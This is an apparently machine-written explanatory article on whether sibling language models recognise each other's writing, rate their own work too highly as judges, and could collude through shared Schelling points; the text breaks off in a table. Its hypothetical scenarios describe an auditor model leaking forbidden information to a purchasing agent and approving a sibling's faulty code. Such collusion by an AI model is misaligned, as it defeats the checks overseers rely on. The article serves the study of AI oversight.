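# Self-recognition and collusion among models fine-tuned from one base model

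## What are descendants of one base model, and what would it take for them to collude?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Training one is expensive, so developers rarely build a new model for each job and instead adapt one general model. A program that writes software and a program that negotiates prices may therefore both descend from the same model. Researchers have begun to study whether such models can recognize one another's writing, whether they rate it too highly, and whether two of them will make the same choice without communicating, even where the people running them have forbidden it.

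### From one base model to several specialists

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but which nobody has yet trained to behave in a particular way.

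Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually with far less data than the original training. A developer can show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model keeps its changed weights whatever prompt it receives next. Prompting only adds instructions to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged, so the instructions have no effect once someone deletes them.

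Suppose a manufacturing firm obtains a base model and fine-tunes three copies of it. The firm trains a coder on programs and software tests. It trains an auditor on accounts and code reviews to check the coder's programs and the firm's payments. It trains a purchasing agent on negotiations to bargain with suppliers and place orders. The three models are siblings because they started from the same weights, though each now has different weights.

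AI developers already make siblings like these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, each of which went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar procedure, except that the developers first fine-tuned the base model to reason before answering, and only then split it into a general-task model, a general agent and a coding agent. Those three therefore share some fine-tuning as well as pretraining. In both projects, the developers later combined the specialists into a single model, so neither case shows siblings working side by side as the firm's would.

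The firm could also end up with siblings by accident. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One modest family, which began with a model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that over 60% of models on the site lacked information about their ancestry. If the firm buys its auditor from an outside supplier to get an independent check, it may therefore be buying a sibling of its coder without knowing it.

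### Kinship by weights and kinship by data

Two models can be related because they descend from the same trained weights or because they learned from the same material. Models share material when developers train them on much the same text, or train one on the other's outputs. The degrees of relatedness that matter for the evidence combine these two links in different ways.

| Relation | What the two have in common | Example |
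|---|---|---|
| Copies | Identical weights | Two running instances of the auditor, each with its own pile of invoices |
| Differently prompted copies | Identical weights, different instructions | One auditor instance with orders to check code, another with orders to check payments |
| Parent and fine-tuned child | The child's weights started as the parent's | The base model and the coder |
| Siblings | Both sets of weights started from one base model | The coder and the auditor |
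| Other sizes in one product series | Often data only | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Teacher and student | Data, and sometimes weights too | The coder and a model from another maker that the firm trains on the coder's answers |

A shared product name doesn't reliably show whether models come from one base model or only share training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters (roughly, weights), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek set up the two networks separately and pretrained each on 32 to 33 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from a corpus built for the whole series. The two models are therefore related only through their training data.

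Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can also mislead. It relates a student to its teacher through data, but the two are also related through weights if they started from the same base model. Published classifications do not always separate these cases. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models grade the work of related models, classifies pairs as the same model, related by inheritance, or members of the same family. Its "inheritance" category covers both fine-tuning a model's own weights and training a different base model on its outputs. The firm's coder and its base model are related in the first way, while models related in the second way may share no weights.

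One experiment bears directly on how much the difference matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through data unrelated to the trait. They fine-tuned a teacher to favour a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student on the filtered numbers and measured how much more likely it had become to name that animal, compared with control students trained on numbers from an unaltered model.

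Among small models from the Pythia research series, when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any control, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two shared random starting weights but were trained on their pretraining text in different orders, the share fell to 47% and the median gain to 6 points. When they shared the training order but not the starting weights, the figures were 16% and about 2 points. When they shared neither, the figures were 19% and just under 1 point, although even those pairs were trained on the same body of text.

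Shared random starting weights are a much weaker link than the one between the firm's specialists, because they exist before any training. Only the same-model pairs are fully kin by weights, and they scored far above the other pairs in this test. That fits the remark in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from one model. But the advantage depended on the training method, and same-model pairs had no consistent lead when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In a second series of models, OLMo, sharing a pretraining corpus had a slightly larger effect than sharing starting weights.

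So a link through weights can be strong without being necessary, and a link through data also matters somewhat. The experiment measured what passes between models during training, not whether they recognize each other or coordinate. Still, it is a reason to check whether the "related" models in any experiment were linked through weights, data, or both.

Models that are closer on the family tree also don't necessarily resemble each other more. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than parents resembled their children. They compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, so the finding reflects what developers tend to change when they fine-tune. It doesn't show whether siblings also behave more alike.

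### Schelling points and collusion

Agents coordinate when their choices fit together, for instance when both pick the same option and only a match is useful. The obvious way to do this is to talk beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling studied what happens when people cannot, asking where two strangers should go if they must meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that parties choose without communicating because each expects it to stand out to the others.

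*Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005) gives the economist's own account of the answers. Schelling was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, and a large share of the students he asked chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, under the clock. Most men and women in New England attended separate colleges, so couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer because, although the station was still there, they no longer had the habit that had made it stand out.

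The puzzle first occurred to him on a drive across the country with two friends, after they lost one of the group for a while in San Antonio. The three spent an afternoon working out, separately and in silence, where they would meet if it happened again in another city. That evening they found they had all chosen the main post office. Each had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out, and that public transport reached. The town hall and the police station also met those criteria, but all three friends were collecting letters from home at post offices along the route, which broke the tie. They were able to choose the same place without talking because they reasoned in the same way and shared a recent history.

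The firm's specialists might use a file as their meeting place. Suppose that all three can write to a shared drive, and that the firm forbids the auditor to reveal which invoices it will inspect next. If the auditor puts the list in a file named "notes", and the purchasing agent looks there first, the purchasing agent gets the list without anyone having arranged where to leave it. Deployed agents did share information against their developers' intent in 2026.

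Collusion is coordination between AI systems that breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the people who deployed them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also requires that the collaboration be secret and that it benefit the colluding parties at others' expense. Both conditions fit language models poorly. The auditor and the purchasing agent may gain nothing from the leaked list and may leave it in plain view, but the firm's audit has still failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that it can be hard to ascribe intent to simple ones. Its example is the German petrol market, where stations adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, apparently because the algorithms had adapted to keep prices up. Economists call this tacit collusion,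 because the parties do not communicate. Many schemes for controlling AI have one model check another's work, and these schemes are weaker if the two models collude.

A shared blind spot can look like collusion from outside. The auditor may approve a faulty program from the coder because both models inherited the same gap in their knowledge. The firm has then lost its check, but the models have not coordinated. They have coordinated if the auditor finds the fault and approves the program anyway to help the coder. Because the firm's records show the same approval in both cases, an experimenter has to plant a fault that the auditor can demonstrably find before treating its failure to report the fault as evidence of collusion.

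### Four things to test separately

Talk of related models "working together" runs together several abilities and tendencies. Applied to the firm, they come to four questions:

- Can the auditor tell that the coder wrote a program, rather than a person or an unrelated model?
- Does the auditor give the coder's program a higher mark than its quality warrants? Answering this takes some independent measure of quality, because the program may simply be good.
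- Do the auditor and the purchasing agent have a common Schelling point? That is, if each must choose a file with no chance to confer, do they choose the same one?
- Are they willing to use it against a rule? The auditor must leave the list there, and the purchasing agent must read it, although the firm has forbidden this.

A positive answer to one of these questions is little evidence for a positive answer to the others. An auditor might reliably identify the coder's work and still grade it strictly. It might also overrate that work without recognising it, because both models learned to like the same style. Two specialists might agree on the obvious file but both refuse to put forbidden information in it. They might also both be willing to break the rule but leave their notes in different places. A lenient audit requires only favouritism, while the invoice leak requires only a common Schelling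 point and the willingness to use it.

Neither of those routes involves recognition, not even the Schelling point, although Schelling's friends knew whom they were trying to find. A language model uses its weights to turn a prompt into a probability for each possible answer. If two models' weights both put most of the probability on "notes", they will usually pick "notes", and neither needs any information about the other's ancestry. In the extreme case, copies that always give the same response to the same prompt will match every time.

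*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work with people to distinguish three ways in which players can arrive at the same answer. They may favour the same option without trying to match anyone. They may reason about what the other player is likely to find prominent. Or they may look for an option that is unique in some respect, as the Eiffel Tower is among meeting places in Paris. A player can use the last two with a stranger, and the first does not require knowing that there is another player. In the paper's experiments, language models gave the same answer as another copy of themselves 58% of the time when the prompt mentioned no partner. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player in its reasoning, but had little effect on how often the answers matched.

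That evidence concerns copies. The firm's specialists have different weights and would normally have different prompts too, so their answers could diverge. Still, even if the firm stripped the names from every document and rewrote the coder's programs in a neutral style, which might well prevent recognition, the same mechanism could keep leading the auditor and purchasing agent to choose the same file.

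Recognition may matter more for willingness to collude. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes an argument from decision theory about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. A player facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. An auditor that recognized the purchasing agent as its sibling could reason the same way about a forbidden exchange and expect the sibling to join in. This inference is sound only if fine-tuning left the two models similarly willing to break the rule.

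## Can a language model recognise its own writing?

Researchers have mostly studied whether a model can recognise its own writing. This is easier than the auditor's task of recognising a program written by the coder, a sibling fine-tuned from the same base model. In their experiments, one copy of a model writes a text, and another copy, which has no record of writing it, has to identify its source. The competing texts come from people or unrelated models. A model that fails this test is unlikely to do better at recognising a sibling's writing.

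### The summary experiments of 2024

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had three chat models (base models fine-tuned to answer users) summarise news articles that already had human-written summaries. The models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, are now long out of date, but much of the later work disputes this study.

In the pairwise test, a model saw the article and two summaries and had to pick the one it had written. Models tend to favour whichever option comes first or last, so the researchers asked every question twice with the order swapped. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 48% and 54%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its own from the other two models'.

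In the single-text test, the model saw one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish its own summaries from others at all, but it nearly always answered "no". For every source, including itself, GPT-4 gave an average probability below 20% that it had written the summary, while the other two models gave averages above 70%.

The researchers then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries. On one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its self-preference score, the average probability it gave to its own summary when asked which of two it preferred, rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Training on one collection of articles also improved recognition on the other. The paper reports that Llama 2 scored more than 90% after the same training, but the scores in its results table are between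 0.45 and 0.79.

Panickssery and colleagues argued from this that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Other results gave some further support. Human judges preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time, so GPT-4's much stronger preference for its own summaries went beyond any difference in quality. When the researchers attached false author labels to the BBC summaries, GPT-4's self-preference fell from 0.73 to 0.32, although on the other collection it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The models also did not generally favour summaries written by their fine-tuned versions, which counts against the idea that better writing had raised both scores.

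The researchers conceded that a correlation could not prove the causal claim, and one of their controls seems to me to weaken it further.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, and found the same linear relationship between recognition and preference in these models. After training to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on one collection. Both answers changed together although the training had nothing to do with authorship, as would happen if the model had begun to answer every question of this form by length. The two answers evidently share a cause, but that cause need not be recognition. Later researchers have proposed other causes, such as the familiarity of the wording.

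### Later tests that disagree

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* on the security questions banks use. They had ten models write questions that would help a model recognise its own answer, collected every model's answers, and removed any that named a model or company. Each model then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

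Some models did well at identifying their own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, far below chance. Weaker models kept choosing stronger models' answers, and the resulting ranking resembled a public leaderboard except for GPT-4's position. The pattern held when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the best answer, regardless of which model had written it.

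The summary experiments are hard to interpret because GPT-4 was both the best at recognising its own summaries and the model whose summaries people liked most. If models had picked the better summary when asked which one they wrote, the ranking would have been much the same. This doesn't explain the results for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which had learned from labelled examples to identify its own summaries. There were exceptions in the security-question test too, where a few questions gave accuracies above 90%, usually because a model had used a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

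*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) used a harder task, where a model continues the opening of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the original. The results were mixed. According to *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), several larger models succeeded, the small Llama 2 did not, and much depended on the prompt. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) reran the task as one of 15 tests on 18 models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15, so it at least beat guessing on this one.

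The clearest negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025), which tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 200 stories, explanations and opinion pieces, half of them about 100 words long and half about 500. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and answered whether it had written them. Only 100 of each thousand were its own, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%.

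None of the ten models did better than that. Their mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. The lowest score, 11.4%, is about what a model would get by always answering "yes". In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten and were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, they chose GPT or Claude models 97.7% of the time, although those models had written 40% of the texts, and only four of the ten ever named themselves.

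### How much of the conflict comes from the tests?

A score below 90% in that yes-or-no test doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own writing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 70% of its own texts and 30% of texts by others. It separates the two groups fairly well, but it makes 270 mistakes on the 900 texts by others and scores only 70% overall. Signal detection theory treats each judgment as a comparison between a noisy impression and a threshold. Under its standard assumptions, the same model would pick its own text out of a pair 77% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4 did in 2024.

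Bai and colleagues also reported the F1 score, which is harder to score well on by always answering "no". It combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. The imaginary model would get about 32%, and all ten real ones fell below 30%. A model that was good at recognising its own writing should have scored higher, unless it was also very reluctant to claim any text. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes", so we can learn little from their answers about whether they could tell their own texts from others. In one case, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

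Models cannot default to "no" in the list task, so its near-chance result is stronger evidence that they do not recognise their own writing. But the task also requires a model to connect its style with its name. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that yes-or-no answers can hide some of a model's ability when its threshold for calling a text AI-written is high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages and later judged whether messages came from a person or an AI, which is a different question from whether they had written the messages themselves. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. Yet in its confidence ratings, Opus rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 69% to 90% of the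 time, depending on the prompt.

A pair of texts helps because the model can compare them and needs no threshold. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied three small models whose accuracy averaged between 39% and 49% when they saw one text at a time. The researchers fitted a classifier to each model's internal activations and edited the model's answers to match the classifier's. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. The activations therefore differed by author, but only a separate classifier trained on labelled examples could use the difference, so this is weak evidence that the models recognised anything themselves.

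Longer texts offer more clues to style, but in *Know Thyself?* accuracy fell on them as some models' answers became more skewed towards one option, and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to answering mostly "yes". Differences in length can also reveal the author. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, at first distinguished its texts from those of other AI models in three of four collections. But its texts were often longer, and most of that ability disappeared when the researchers cut all texts to the same length. It could still tell its own writing from human writing. The model had largely been recognising length and the general style of AI assistants rather than its own individual style.

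### What post-training adds

The same two researchers compared the chat model with its own base model, a parent and its fine-tuned child. This bears on the firm's specialists, because the base model is the part they share. In the single-text test against human writing, where guessing earns 50%, the two scored as follows:

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail stories | 57.2% | 50.0% |
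| One-sentence summaries of BBC stories | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and answers drawn from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of human texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did modestly better than chance on all but the Wikipedia texts, and the base model never beat chance. In the paired tests, the base model wrongly treated greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text. Ackerman and Panickssery inferred that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model, gives a model experience of its own output.

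One objection is that base models have little practice at answering questions of any kind. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring models' entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, as they read different texts, instead of asking them questions. Five chat models from different developers were each more certain when reading their own responses than when reading any of the others'. The gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

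They then followed one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its training. The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text. A difference appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended the difference to text not labelled as the assistant's, and reinforcement learning widened it. Neither fine-tuning on example answers nor preference training uses text the model has just produced, so practice with its own output cannot fully explain the difference.

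Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether texts were written by a human or an AI. On average, the post-trained versions' answers separated the two less well. In a separate training study, adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts improved answers about newspaper and textbook writing but reversed answers about chat messages.

The firm's coder and auditor therefore probably inherit no working self-recognition from a true base model. Each would develop any self-recognition separately, during fine-tuning on different data. If the firm started from a finished chat model instead, both could inherit some.

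### What could a model go by?

The simplest possible explanation is that a model recognises its own familiar style, and Ackerman and Panickssery found a corresponding pattern in a chat model's activations. They subtracted the model's average activations on human texts from its average activations on its own texts, which gave a direction in activation space. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model claim nearly any text as its own, and shifting them the opposite way made it deny having written nearly any text. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts it claimed from about half to under 30%.

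The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex. The direction therefore seems to mark a chat assistant's style, which many models share. A dry technical program written by the coder might register as someone else's work. The base model's activations also differed with style, but they were not reliably connected to its answers. Post-training appears to have added that connection.

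Low surprise at one's own text would be a better clue, but models make little use of it when asked who wrote a text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found its own continuation less surprising than the human one in 99% of pairs. Yet its judgments correlated only weakly with surprise (at most 0.16 across all the comparisons), and it would usually have done better by relying on surprise alone. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) adds that the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct correctly denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it could predict them almost word for word.

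That larger model did much better on unlabelled text. It assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries and nearly zero to having written human ones, but the probability was about as high for its base model's summaries as for its own. G. then had differently prompted copies write the summaries. The unprompted model assigned a probability of 0.89 to having written the summaries by a copy playing a librarian, and 0.05 to having written those by a copy playing a pirate. Each test used only about 30 summaries, but the large gap suggests that a one-line instruction can stop a model from recognising the writing of a copy with identical weights.

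A model may also check its words against what it was about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of the word to the model's activations before the point where the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the representation after that point had no such effect.

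G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They could make the model report that someone else had written the start of its answer by swapping its stored internal states for those from a different prompt. The effect did not pass through the model's internal record of surprise, so the check on intentions and that record seem to be separate mechanisms. The check also depends on states left over from the conversation in which the model wrote the text, and another copy that opens the text in a file does not have those states.

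### Recognising one's own turn in a conversation

In a conversation, a model can also use labels to identify its own writing. Chat software wraps each message in markers that show whether it came from the assistant, the user or the system (the developer's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested what models do with these labels by placing the same neutral paragraph in each of the three roles and comparing the internal activations. The paragraph was not written by the model under test, so the model could not recognise it by its style.

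In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representation of the version in the assistant's turn was distinct from those of the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify that version as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the paragraph was in its own turn and at most 0.07 otherwise. The other six had the internal difference but did not identify the version as their own, and no model without the difference could identify its own messages.

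The researchers also tested whether the mark caused the reports, in six of the seven models that could make them. When they replaced the marked part of the activations with values from a user's message, the rate at which the models answered "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. Much of the effect can come from formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's software adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages, and when the researchers removed it, the model's probability of answering "you" without first reasoning dropped from 0.79 to 0.10.

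This ability doesn't help the auditor recognise the coder. The coder's program would normally reach the auditor as a user's message or a file, so the label would identify it as foreign, as it would a program written by another copy of the auditor. If someone pasted the coder's program into one of the auditor's earlier turns, an auditor that carried the mark would be liable to treat the program as its own.

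## Does a model favour its own writing because it recognises it?

Panickssery and colleagues argued that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. But most models are poor at recognising their own unlabelled text, and researchers still find that models used as judges pick their own answers too often. This could happen for other reasons. The judge's answer may be better, or its wording may be easy to approve because the judge would have written something similar. The judge may be unable to solve the problem, and so misjudge everyone's answers, including its own. Someone may also have told it who the author was. In nearly all the experiments on this question, one copy of a model judges what another copy wrote under a different prompt, so any conclusion about siblings is an inference.

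### When the judge's answer really is better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series each compared their own answers with answers from the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. To separate deserved from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

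Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, and the answers they chose were mostly correct. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen model chose its own answer from a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally made this mistake more often, though the trend was weaker for programs.

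The two results are compatible. If a judge always votes for itself and its answer is better in 95 of every 100 pairs, 95% of its votes for itself are correct, but it also votes for itself in all five pairs it should lose. A strong model will get a high share of correct votes for itself almost automatically, so any bias has to show up in the pairs it should lose.

However, those pairs are a skewed sample because they include only questions the judge has already got wrong. A model that gave a wrong answer will probably make the same mistake when judging it, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

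### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement. If the judge votes for its own answer with 40% probability and for the replacement with 38%, only 2 percentage points can be self-preference. The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero or less.

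They reran four earlier studies with this control, including those of Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. Some of the results were:

| Judge and task | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over its vote for the stand-ins | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points | 2,261 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
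| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported, but 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant after controlling for it. The body of the paper makes clear that 89.6% is the share of the preference that the control removes, although the abstract seems to suggest that it is the share found in the results that remained significant.

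Half the results can remain statistically significant even when nine-tenths of the effect disappears, because a significance test is designed to detect whether an effect differs from zero and gives little information about its size. On general instructions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B kept only about an eighth of its apparent self-preference, but with 2,261 items the remaining excess of 4.9 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

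The remaining 10.4% is also an average over very different models, some of which kept much more. A judge whose self-preference falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that kept a lot. Llama-3.3-70B kept over a third of its apparent self-preference on factual questions, and the larger Qwen models kept a good deal of theirs on several tasks.

GPT-4's result matters most for the original claim because GPT-4 recognised its own summaries best in 2024. Under the control, it was more likely to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for its own, so the self-preference that the recognition theory was meant to explain may not have existed. The result isn't decisive, because the other models included DeepSeek-V3, a newer model whose summaries may have been better even when they lost to the same reference, and because GPT-5 rather than a person decided which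 summaries had lost.

Results for newer judges are less reassuring on code. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed twelve models one program at a time and asked whether it met a single requirement, which the researchers could check by running a test. When a program failed a requirement, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own as if an unrelated model had written it. When the researchers kept only the requirements that both GPT-5's program and a rival's had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as lenient towards its own program, depending on the rival.

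Ratios like these can be large because the errors are rare, and GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97% of the time. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", only two of the twelve judges showed a significant self-preference. But general uncertainty does not easily explain the result for code, since GPT-5 caught the same kind of failure in other models' programs. It may have misread the problem the same way when writing and when judging.

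More careful reasoning might reduce self-preference, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent once they applied their control, and some Qwen models became more self-preferring. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simple instructions.

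Some models favour other models' writing over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two outside models had scored nearly equally. Eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answers 31 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own 23 points less often.

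The baseline that Yang and colleagues took from pairs written by two other models can't remove a judge's general liking for a style, although they intended it to. It counts each pair from both sides, so a liking for one answer cancels out and only the judge's indecision remains. A judge that both likes and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

### When the wording is familiar

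A model can favour its own style without recognising it as its own. The most developed version of this idea uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and a perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

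*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving its list. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response.

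Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of six open models favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) response more strongly than people did. These four did so to a similar degree whether or not one of the responses was their own. The researchers concluded that low perplexity, rather than authorship, explained self-preference.

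That conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI did not make GPT-4's perplexities available, so the researchers could not test their explanation on the model with by far the largest bias. One of the four models that rated unsurprising text higher, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own responses. A follow-up with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models found the same preference, but only for responses written by other models.

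Later results also suggest that perplexity is at most part of the answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages, and their preferences correlated only weakly with differences in perplexity, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Pombal and colleagues used nine open models as judges and looked only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met in their own code as in unrelated models' code, though the ratio was only 1.03 for medical answers.

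They also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge claimed as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it said it hadn't written. This is some of the best recent evidence for the recognition theory, but it is a correlation. Davidson and colleagues had found that models asked to pick out their own answer tend to pick the best one. A judge that both claims and passes programs because it thinks they are good would produce the same two ratios.

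G. intervened on familiarity directly by shifting a model's activations along directions associated with its uncertainty and surprise. This could make the model label nearly every summary as its own, or almost none. But the shift affected human summaries just as much as the model's own, and it worked through the text around the summary rather than the summary itself. It changed how readily the model answered "me", not how well it recognised its writing.

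### Hiding the author by rewriting

If recognition causes self-preference, then disguising the author should reduce it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this with questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an answer and explained it, then judged its own response against another model's. They focused on pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In those pairs, claiming to have written a response and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63.

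An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's response with synonyms. All five judges in the main experiment became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and recognition also fell. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited versions. The edits also changed a judge's verdicts more when it was judging its own response than when it was comparing two other models' responses.

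This looks like good evidence for recognition, but the detailed figures fit it less well. In a second group of four judges, the changes were as follows:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

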